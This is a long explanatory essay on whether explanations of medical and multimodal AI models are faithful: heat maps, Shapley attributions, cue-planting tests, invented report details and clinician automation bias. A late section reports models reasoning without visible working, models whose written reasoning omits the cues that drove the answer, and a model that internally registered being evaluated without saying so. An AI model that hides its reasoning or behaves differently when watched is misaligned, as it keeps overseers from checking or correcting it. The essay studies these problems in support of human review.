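**αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)** and **L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)**

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map, Z is the number of cells in it and L is the finished heat map.

Suppose one filter responds to a blurred lung edge and another to drainage tubes, each with a strength of 1 at its own spot. If their weights for "fluid" are 0.2 and 0.9, the lung edge scores 0.2 and the tube 0.9, so the tube is the brightest area on the heat map.

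Step 4 throws away evidence against the finding. The grid is also coarse. In one network trained on chest X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), a 10 × 10 grid covered an image 320 pixels wide. Each cell therefore covered a square 32 pixels wide, which could easily contain a small nodule and much healthy lung.

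### Boxes and attention maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also simplified their heat maps into boxes by keeping only the values above 15% of the maximum and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected area.

Developers can instead train a model to output boxes, using images on which people have drawn them. Such a box is a prediction of where the fluid is. It may be right or wrong, and it does not show why the model predicted fluid there. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tests heat maps designed to explain the output of box-drawing models, which would be unnecessary if the boxes explained themselves. The same applies to coordinates that a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, writes in its answer. The two kinds of box can look identical on a radiologist's screen.

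Most current multimodal models are transformers, which compute attention weights that set how much each piece of the input draws on every other piece. It is easy to make an attention map by colouring an image according to these weights, but Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that the weights show where information flows, not whether it decided the answer. Agarwal cites work in which masking a highly attended region could leave the prediction unchanged, and experiments on language models in which researchers altered the attention weights without altering the output.

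### Dividing the credit between an image and a text

A modality score is usually calculated from Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's reward fairly among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs and the reward is the output score. The Shapley value of an input is the change in the output when that input is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

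A hypothetical model reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and outputs a probability of pneumonia. It gives 0.10 with both inputs blanked out, 0.40 with only the X-ray, 0.30 with only the notes, and 0.90 with both. The X-ray adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The notes add 0.20 or 0.50, so their Shapley value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

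The interaction between the two inputs is what they add jointly beyond what each adds alone:

**both − X-ray only − notes only + neither = 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30**

The Shapley values add half of this 0.30 to each input's credit, where readers can't distinguish it from the rest. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical ones.

| Hypothetical model | Neither | X-ray only | Notes only | Both | Shapley value, X-ray | Shapley value, notes | Interaction |
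|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up separate evidence | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Needs the combination | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.30 |
| Can manage with either | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

A display reading "X-ray 56%, notes 44%" would be correct for both of the first two models, although one adds up separate evidence from each source and the other needs the combination. A score called InterSHAP distinguishes them by reporting the share of the output that comes from interactions between modalities. Applied to the single case in the table, the same idea gives 0% for the model that adds up separate evidence and 37.5% for the other. *MSCR* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to use all their modalities, uses InterSHAP as one measure of its success.

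### From two inputs to patches and words

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, cut the image into patches and the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and estimated a Shapley value for each. They then ignored the signs, since evidence against an answer is still evidence that the model used, and computed

**text share = Σ|φ(text)| / (Σ|φ(text)| + Σ|φ(image)|)**

where φ is the Shapley value of one piece. With 40 pieces, an exact calculation would need about a trillion runs of the model, so they sampled 81 combinations.

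Earlier researchers had measured how much a model's accuracy fell without the image. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this measure fails when the model is wrong. If a model misreads an X-ray and would also be wrong without it, its accuracy is zero both times, so the X-ray seems not to matter even though it caused the mistake. This is a serious defect for human oversight, because the wrong outputs are the ones the reviewer has to catch.

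The tests used models that were current at the time and measured them on judging whether a caption matched a photograph. For matching pairs, the text share was 36% for LXMERT, 50% for CLIP and 63% for one version of ALBEF. LXMERT's share rose to 63% when the caption did not match, so a single figure for a model can be a poor guide to a particular case. The text share was also unrelated to accuracy on a harder set of captions. Another version of ALBEF gave almost every pair the same answer, yet its text share was an unremarkable 63% to 64%.

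*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures interactions between individual image patches and words. For each pair, it computes the same four-term difference as above, with the other patches and words randomly present or hidden, and averages the results. A positive value means synergy, where the patch and the word contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means suppression.

One of their tests used GestaltMML, a model that diagnoses rare genetic conditions from photographs of faces. It correctly diagnosed one patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and synergy made up 54% of the total interaction. It misdiagnosed another patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome as having Robinow syndrome. In that case, synergy made up 46%, with suppression around the eyes and mouth, where the useful evidence was.

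The same paper's results on everyday photographs suggest that this is not a reliable warning sign. Synergy was only 41% when a model correctly answered that two dogs were not both white, but 62% for a wrong answer about the colour of a bottle top. Across 500 cases from each dataset, average synergy was almost the same for everyday photographs (51.5%) and rare diseases (51.7%), although accuracy was 75% for the photographs and 63% for the diseases. Synergy describes how a model combined its inputs, and I don't expect a doctor could use it to spot errors.

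MultiSHAP only has to query the model, so in principle it could work on a closed commercial system that returned a score for its answer. Wang and Wang ran it on smaller open models, and one case took 70 seconds on a laptop at their usual setting.

### What separate explanations leave out

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop explaining each modality of a multimodal model separately. In the main example, a model reads a chest X-ray and clinical notes and reports pneumonia. One tool colours the hazy parts of the lungs and another highlights "cough" in the notes. These explanations would look much the same even if the model had relied only on the notes, so a clinician who finds both sensible may wrongly conclude that the model confirmed the symptoms on the X-ray.

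The problem is even clearer with the newsroom's video detector. The lips and the soundtrack may each seem normal, and the only evidence of fakery may be the timing between them. Neither a heat map over the mouth nor a highlighted stretch of audio can show that mismatch.

Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations. First, if blanking out a modality changes the output substantially, the explanation for that modality must change accordingly. If the X-ray had no effect on the output, for example, the explanation must assign it no importance. Second, the parts that an explanation marks in each modality must be both sufficient and necessary for the output. Third, the explanation must stay stable under trivial changes to the input. In one demonstration, slightly altering a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle left the model's caption unchanged, but the explanation now ranked the concept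 "memes" above "puppy".

The argument is convincing about what separate maps cannot show, though Agarwal does not measure how often they mislead anyone. The first requirement is also incomplete. The table includes a model that can manage with either the X-ray or the notes, so blanking out either one alone changes nothing. A hospital that removed one input at a time would conclude that the model used neither. To find the overlap, it would have to test all four combinations of present and blanked-out inputs. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanation methods for multimodal transformers and similar models, also concludes that the tools need considerable refinement before they work well on several modalities.

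### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained model should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the output end and redrawing the maps each time. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also stayed the same.

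In a second test they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared the maps again. Guided Backprop still marked plausible parts of the image. A simple edge detector, which has no training, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. With other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

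*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task and the images. Guided Backprop passed a modified version of the test on purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on what the model learned, and the model may have learned to look for drainage tubes. In 2026, Grad-CAM maps from both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained passed the test easily, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.13 between the maps before and after randomising the final layer. The maps were still almost useless for finding the networks' mistakes.

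### Deleting the marked region

Deletion tests check more directly whether the marked region affected the output. In Agarwal's version, the tester first keeps only the marked parts of one modality, and the output should barely change. The tester then removes only those parts, and the output should change a lot. If a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 and the map is good, the probability might be 0.88 in the first test and 0.35 in the second.

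A tester who removes part of an image has to decide what to put in its place. A black rectangle on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, so the score might fall because the image looks strange. Retraining the model on altered images can reduce this problem, but then the tester is studying a different model from the one the hospital uses.

Agarwal reports a deletion experiment on vision-language models by Neo and colleagues (2024). Deleting the image tokens that covered an object generally harmed the models' ability to identify it more than deleting the tokens that a gradient method ranked as most important. The gradient method apparently missed much of the information the models used.

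A heat map can pass a deletion test even when the model's output is wrong. If the map highlights the drainage tube, and erasing the tube lowers the probability of fluid from 0.90 to 0.20, the explanation is faithful even though the draft is wrong.

### Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline

Localisation tests compare a heat map with the place where an expert sees the finding. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven heat map methods on ten findings this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). All seven did consistently worse than radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes, where a reader would presumably most welcome help.

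Newer results are no better. Chapagai and colleagues counted a hit when the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists marking the same findings. The convolutional network's rate ranged from 5% for thickening of the lung lining at two hospitals in Vietnam to 96% for enlarged hearts, which cover a much larger area, at the hospital that supplied its training data.

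When a heat map misses the outlined region, either the map misrepresents the model or the model used something outside the outline. The map that highlights the drainage tube would fail a localisation test because it accurately shows what the model used. *MedicalPatchNet* avoids part of this ambiguity with a classifier that works patch by patch and is explainable by design, so no separate method is needed to infer afterwards what it relied on. On ten findings, it separated sick from healthy patients about as well as a conventional network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908, where 0.5 is chance.

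### Credit for scans that nobody took

Patients often haven't had some of the tests on which a multimodal model was trained. The software then has to fill in the missing data, for instance with an average value, and the explanation may attribute part of the prediction to a scan that was never done. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution and measures it as the absent modalities' share of the total absolute Shapley values.

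Kamalov's study used 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete records. A model predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months from six kinds of data, with brain scans entered as measurements. Kamalov hid every combination of the four most expensive kinds: MRI, a PET scan for amyloid protein, spinal fluid and a genetic test. Depending on which of five methods handled the gaps, 12% to 23% of the credit for the predictions went to data the model never received. This rose to 28% to 45% when all four were missing. Replacing missing values with averages and flagging them as missing gave the lowest figures.

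Accuracy figures would not have revealed the phantom attribution, because the model's score for separating the two groups fell only from about 0.91 to between 0.88 and 0.90. The choice of baseline could also hide it completely. When Kamalov measured credit relative to an average patient, filling gaps with averages seemed to give absent data no credit, because the filler and the baseline were identical. The same method gave absent data 18% of the credit when the baseline was a sample of real patients.

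A score that credits the filler may be faithful to the model, because the filler was an input and influenced the output. But it misrepresents the evidence about the patient. A doctor who sees "amyloid scan: lowers risk" will assume there was a scan and may decide not to order one, although restoring the real amyloid result moved the predicted risk by at least ten percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases. Language models that write reports from these scores can repeat the error.

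### The right place and the wrong finding

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a finding is more likely to be correct when its map passes the weight test and the map's colour falls in a sensible part of the chest. They ran their two networks on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Vietnam, and measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. A map with 90% of its colour in a region that covers 60% of the image would score 1.5 (90 divided by 60).

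At the training hospital, this score separated correct findings from false alarms no better than chance for the convolutional network (0.48) and barely better for the transformer (0.52). The models' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011 at any site. It made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Vietnam, because more concentrated maps accompanied correct findings there, whereas at the training hospital they had accompanied wrong ones slightly more often. In Vietnam, 57% of that network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

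This is partly because, in a convolutional network of this type, the values in the full map, before step 4 removes the negative ones, add up to the model's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map is the score spread out over the image, so it cannot be used to check the score independently. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding.

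The study tested image-only models and had no human readers. It checked whether the marked spot lay in the chest, which is a much cruder test than checking, as a radiologist would, whether the spot resembles the finding. Some of the false alarms at the training hospital may also have been real findings missing from the hospital's error-prone labels.

But even a more precise map would not show whether the software had interpreted the marked area correctly. A white area at the base of the lung can be fluid, pneumonia or collapsed lung, and a box around it would be in the right place for all three. When face-matching software confuses an applicant with a lookalike, the colouring may fall on the eyes and nose, as it would for a true match.

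Missed findings normally get no mark. With the cut-offs set at its training hospital, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of fluid within the lungs at that hospital but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients reasonably well by how likely they were to have the condition, so resetting the cut-off on local cases could recover many of the missed ones.

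## Computer tests of written reasons and cited sources

A written reason can give a radiologist something specific to check. For example, a model might write that a white area at the base of the lung is fluid because its upper edge curves up towards the chest wall. A box around the area would not show whether the model took it for fluid, pneumonia or collapsed lung. But a model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answers, one piece of text at a time, after training on a great deal of human writing. The sentence about the curved edge may therefore describe the evidence behind the answer, or it may simply be what reports of fluid usually contain.

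### Four ways to produce a reason

A vision-language model cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its language component takes these numbers together with the question and predicts the next token. It adds that token to its input, predicts another, and continues until the text is complete. The order of the reason r and the answer a therefore determines which can influence the other. For an image x and a question q, the probability of the whole text is

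**reason first: P(r | x, q) × P(a | x, q, r)**

**answer first: P(a | x, q) × P(r | x, q, a)**

where P(a | x, q, r) is the probability of the answer given the image, the question and the reason already written.

When a model writes its reason first, its answer can depend on that reason, but the model may also draw the answer straight from the image and question, which are still in the input. Writing something first clearly does help sometimes. Vision-language models do worse on a question like "Where is this actor from?" than on the same question with the actor's name in it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that found the network recognised the face too late for the layers that recall facts. In that research, models did better when they had to write the name before answering.

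If a model chooses its answer before it writes a reason, the reason cannot have influenced the answer. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, a model that answers questions about photographs, such as whether a meal is healthy. One component chooses the answer. A second component takes the photograph, the question and the chosen answer, maps the areas of the photograph to point to, and uses that map to write a sentence supporting the answer, for instance by mentioning a hot dog. The user sees this map, not the attention map of the component that chose the answer. If the answer were wrong, the second component would still write a sentence supporting it. Park and colleagues scored the sentences by their similarity to human explanations, and when they asked people to compare the two, they used only cases that the model had answered correctly.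 Those scores measure how plausible the explanations are, and only in cases where a reviewer has no wrong answer to catch.

Newer models can write box coordinates next to a statement. The coordinates identify the part of the image the statement refers to, but they don't establish that the model's answer depended on that part. A stricter design would crop the image to the box and give the answering model only the crop. The answer then could not depend on a drainage tube outside the crop, although the model would also lose any useful evidence there.

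To cite sources, a system typically runs a search, adds the retrieved passages to the model's input, and has the model write an answer with citations to them. Software can confirm that each citation leads to a real passage, but the model may still have produced the answer from its training and then cited the passage that matched it most closely.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
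|---|---|---|
| Reason before the answer | The model had the reason in its input when it answered | Whether the answer depended on the reason |
| Reason after the answer | The reason did not influence the answer | Whether the reason names the evidence that did |
| Reason tied to a region | The reviewer has a place to check | Whether the region shows what the reason describes, and whether it influenced the answer |
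| Answer with retrieved sources | The source exists and the model received it, if software checks the pointer | Whether the source supports the claim, and whether the model used it |

### What a reviewer can and cannot catch

A written reason can contain an invented detail, such as a fracture in an intact rib, which the radiologist can catch by examining the rib. A cited source can also fail to support the claim. If a draft refusal cites a payslip that shows an income below the limit, the official can catch the error by reading the payslip.

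A reason can also contain an idle detail, which is true but did not affect the answer. For example, a model may cite a blurred lung edge when it actually reported fluid because of the drainage tube. The radiologist cannot discover this from the X-ray, because everything in the reason is correct, so detecting idle details requires experiments on the model. After reading several such reasons, the radiologist may conclude that the model recognises fluid and start checking its reports less closely.

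### Planting a cue and editing the reasoning

In one such experiment, a tester plants a misleading cue and checks whether the model's written reason mentions it. Suppose the tester gives a model 500 X-rays twice, once with a plain request and once with the added remark that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. The answer changes to pneumonia in 60 cases, and the reason mentions the colleague in 15 of them, so the disclosure rate is 25%. In the other 45 cases, the reason omits the remark that changed the answer and might instead cite haze in the lungs.

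Some of those 60 answers might have changed without the remark, because many models answer identical requests differently. The tester should therefore also run the request twice without the remark, to measure this variation. With a multimodal model, the cue can also be part of the image, such as a tube or a technician's marker. A model's explanations may mention written hints but omit visual ones, so a hospital would need to test both. The method covers only the cues that the tester thought to plant.

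In another experiment, the tester edits the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The tester stops the model partway, changes "left" to "right" or deletes a step, and lets it finish. If the answer changes to match, the text influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its own reasoning, or it may have used the image to correct the planted error, which is what a hospital would want. Repeating the edit with a blank image helps to distinguish these two cases, because the model can no longer use the image to correct the error. Testers cannot run this experiment on a reason written after the answer.

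According to earlier research summarised in *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but has little connection to the model's internal computation. The paper also cites a finding that leading vision-language models can score highly on benchmarks without receiving any image.

### Removing the image

If a model gives the same answer when the image is blank, the image details in its explanation were not needed for that answer. To filter two sets of questions, Vo and colleagues replaced each photograph with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of four small open models still answered correctly. They also discarded yes-or-no and either-or questions. Together the two filters removed 23% of 6,300 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 52% of 4,400 questions about plants and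 animals. The share removed by the blank-canvas test alone is unknown, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, a model that answered one of these questions correctly could have done so without the image, even if its explanation cited the markings on an insect's wings.

In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that check scientific claims. Their benchmark contains about 469,000 claims, each paired with a figure and caption from a published paper, and the model has to decide whether they support the claim. To make false claims, the researchers had a language model alter true ones, for example by changing a tumour's size from 2 cm to 4 cm. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims and has a maximum of 100.

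| Model | Medical: full evidence | Medical: no image | Medical: no caption | General science: full evidence | General science: no image | General science: no caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 43.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.4 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| MOCHEG | 71.8 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 50.6 |

Ansari and colleagues conclude that the task requires both image and text. GPT-4o-mini's results on medical claims fit this conclusion, since its score fell by 16.6 points without the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results fit much less well. Its medical score fell by only 2.3 points, even though the benchmark's makers had tried to discard claims that a model could verify from the caption. Perhaps the wording of some claims revealed that they had been altered. An average can hide changes in individual answers, but because the drop was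 so small, a description of the scan in this model's explanation would be weak evidence that its verdict depended on the scan. MOCHEG, an older fact-checking system that Ansari and colleagues retrained for the task, did better on general science without the images. The researchers suspect that the varied scientific images interfered with its processing of the text.

Blanking the whole image shows only whether the image mattered. To test a reason that cites fluid at the left lung base, the tester would have to remove the fluid and leave everything else, including the tube, unchanged. Editing an X-ray that precisely is difficult, and a clumsy edit raises the same problem as the black rectangle in a deletion test.

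Degrading an image rather than removing it tests whether the model reports that it has too little information. Vo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and others in which vision-language models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when prompted to, and gave inaccurate diagnoses anyway.

### Invented details in chest X-ray reports

The best recent figures on invented details come from a study of 478 patients with fever or respiratory symptoms at an emergency department in Seoul. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five medical vision-language models write a report on each patient's chest X-ray. Three chest radiologists then viewed the X-ray and rated these reports along with the original radiologist's report. They saw the reports in random order and were not told the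 source of each.

| Report written by | Invented information | Serious error | Clear language | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 78.1% | 5 words |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 82.9% | 10 words |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 275 words |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 88.0% | 32 words |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 88.4% | 46 words |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 78.4% | 19 words |

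The percentages are shares of all ratings, about 1,430 for each source. "Invented information" here covers only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, the patient's history or an unsupported measurement. In one case, MedVersa's report included a statement about communication with a physician. When MedVersa reported air around the lung of a 35-year-old man who had none, the study counted this as a false finding in the error ratings, not as invented information.

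A report can be free of invented information and still be badly wrong. The radiologists' reports contained almost none, yet raters found a serious error in 13.9% of their ratings of those reports. The radiologists' 0.1% figure is low partly because Lim and colleagues excluded patients whose original reports mentioned an earlier scan and left three reports with measurements out of this count. AIRead did best on both measures, but at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai.

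An invented comparison with an earlier scan is dangerous because it reassures the reader. If a report calls a shadow "unchanged since the previous scan", a doctor may assume that somebody has already seen it and judged it harmless. The models may have learned such phrases from training reports by radiologists who did have an earlier scan. Hospital software could catch many of these errors without a radiologist by flagging any comparison in a report on a patient with no earlier scan on file, but there is no similarly simple check for false findings or omissions.

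The clarity of a report did not indicate its accuracy. Lingshu's reports were rated second-highest for clarity but had by far the most serious errors. In one case, it missed a large collapsed lung that the other four models described correctly.

Sharma and colleagues recorded 501 radiologists from 71 countries thinking aloud about chest X-rays while tracing the relevant areas with a cursor. In a blinded comparison, experts found the radiologists' reasoning more factually accurate than that of leading vision-language models, and linked more accurately to the relevant parts of the image. The radiologists spent a median of 5.3 minutes on each piece of reasoning, so the study compared the models with unusually careful human work.

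When Sharma and colleagues gave models the traced areas as a hint, the models found some of what they had missed and reported fewer findings that weren't there. Some of the errors therefore seem to come from using the wrong part of the image. A radiologist has to examine the X-ray before giving the hint, so it would not save a hospital much reading time.

Even a radiologist's reason is a weak sign of whether the conclusion is right. Among radiologists reading the same images, those who mentioned the patient's history or other clinical context agreed with the original hospital report only 1.4 percentage points more often than those who did not.

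A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misidentifies the subject, or because it identifies the subject correctly but gets a fact about it wrong. Vo and colleagues describe one model that placed a palace from Shenyang in Beijing because it took the building for the Forbidden City. Another wrong answer gave the east coast of North America as the home of a pale tussock moth. The model had recognised the species, but the moth is native to Europe and Asia. To tell these cases apart, the researchers asked each model whether the picture showed the correct species or building, then repeated the question with three wrong names. A model counted as recognising the subject only if it said yes to the correct name and no to all three wrong ones. If it had recognised the subject but answered wrongly, they asked the original question again with the name included.

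The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A clearer photograph might help with the palace, while the moth requires a reference book. In a small trial, Vo and colleagues predicted the type of failure from the model's internal activity before it answered, then applied the matching remedy. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. A reviewer who has only the written reason can make a similar distinction if it names what the model recognised.

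### Sources that do not support the claim

M2-Verify's altered claims also show which kinds of unsupported claim a model is likely to miss. Since every altered claim is false, a model's score on them is in effect the share it rejected. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of six open models on this part of the test, rejected 85.8% of claims that swapped a normal finding for an abnormal one, 61.6% of those that moved a finding to a neighbouring part of the body, and 48.2% of those that reversed a comparison. InternVL3-8B rejected 60.0%, 20.5% and 21.4% of these claims, respectively.

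These are small models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. Extra training on the benchmark's own data also raised the open models' scores considerably. The order of difficulty will probably change less than the percentages. A claim can cite the right figure and use the right vocabulary but place a lesion in the thalamus when the scan shows it in the neighbouring basal ganglia. Such a claim is almost true, so a hurried reviewer could easily miss the error too.

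Models can also repeat the error they are supposed to check. One false claim in the benchmark says a speech recognition system has six repeated blocks, although the diagram shows twelve. One model also wrote six in its explanation. Ansari and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on what it learned in training instead of the diagram, but the model may have copied the number from the claim. An editor who used such a model to check a caption could mistake the repeated error for confirmation that the caption was correct.

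The models that wrote the best explanations were not the best at checking claims. GPT-5-mini came tenth of 12 on medical claims by share of correct verdicts, yet its explanations for those claims scored highest when another AI model graded those of six models, with 9.43 out of 10 for correctness. A medical journal choosing a claim checker by its explanations would have picked one of the least accurate. Twenty human experts who rated 240 explanations saw less difference between models. They gave GPT-5-mini 3.54 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.41 for Pixtral-12B and 3.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The experts could not observe what had determined each verdict, so their ratings come closer to measuring how well the explanation fits the evidence.

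People also find the task hard. When two experts independently judged the same medical claim without knowing the official verdict, they agreed 65.4% of the time. In a separate exercise, experts who could see the official verdict agreed with it for 84.9% of medical claims. Ansari and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the lighter mental load of confirming a verdict. Automation bias would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right because they measure different things. Either way, an expert who agrees with a model's verdict after seeing it provides less independent support than one who reached the same verdict alone.

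### Hard problems without written reasoning

All the tests of the reasoning a model gives before its answer assume that the model needs to write that reasoning down. This assumption is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

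AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The result may not carry over to images. But if a model can do that much mathematics without visible steps, it may also be able to read an X-ray that way, and any reasoning it writes before the answer could have as little effect on the answer as a reason written afterwards.

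In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. They found that models with better initial training on text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI describes the measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

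An alternative is to read the model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to do this. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other approximates the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description could include a false sentence and still allow a good reconstruction. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

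In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that concern about this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity. These methods require access to the numbers inside the model, which a hospital using a closed commercial system does not normally have.

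## Experiments with clinicians

A clinician who cannot look inside a model has to judge its advice from the patient's images, the records and any explanation the software displays. Researchers can test how well clinicians do this by giving them some wrong advice. Few experiments have combined wrong advice with a real multimodal model and its own explanation. In several experiments, the researchers invented the advice or drew the explanation by hand.

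These experiments usually report how often clinicians reached the correct diagnosis, with separate figures for right and wrong AI advice. When the advice is right, a correct diagnosis means the clinician accepted it, so the remaining cases give the false rejection rate. When the advice is wrong, a correct diagnosis means the clinician rejected it and found the right answer. Some clinicians reject the wrong advice but then choose another wrong answer, so the error detection rate can be higher than the published figure.

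### Wrong advice without an explanation

The usual baseline is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

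Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion that overstated the danger.

Of the 40 suggestions, 28 were right, so each had a 70% chance of being right before anyone checked it. Inexperienced radiologists rejected 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones. If they rejected few of the other wrong suggestions, the chance that a suggestion was right stayed at about 70% when they agreed with it. When a very experienced radiologist agreed, the chance rose to at least 78%.

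*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures to real screening. The researchers simulated the AI, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers also acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they never compared these readings with readings done without AI. We therefore don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

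In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from microscope slides. Each pathologist did this once alone and once with predictions, but no explanations, from a model called PulmoFoundation, with four weeks between the two. With the predictions, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and their median time per diagnosis fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

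The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these (77.5%) and was correct in 26 (21.7%). Pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in only 12 of the 93. In the other 81, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the 77.5% is less bad than its similarity to the mammography result suggests.

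PulmoFoundation made most of its mistakes on slides that the pathologists also misread, whereas researchers who simulate wrong advice can attach it to easy cases. Simulated advice may therefore exaggerate how many correct diagnoses a real system would turn into wrong ones. The pathologists were still a weak check on the model, because they failed to catch more than three quarters of its errors.

The pathologists also rejected roughly 350 correct predictions and 27 wrong ones. The model's predictions alone would have been correct in 97.7% of readings. With the model, the pathologists did much better than they had unaided, but worse than the model by itself. A persuasive explanation could therefore raise accuracy here without helping the pathologists catch errors.

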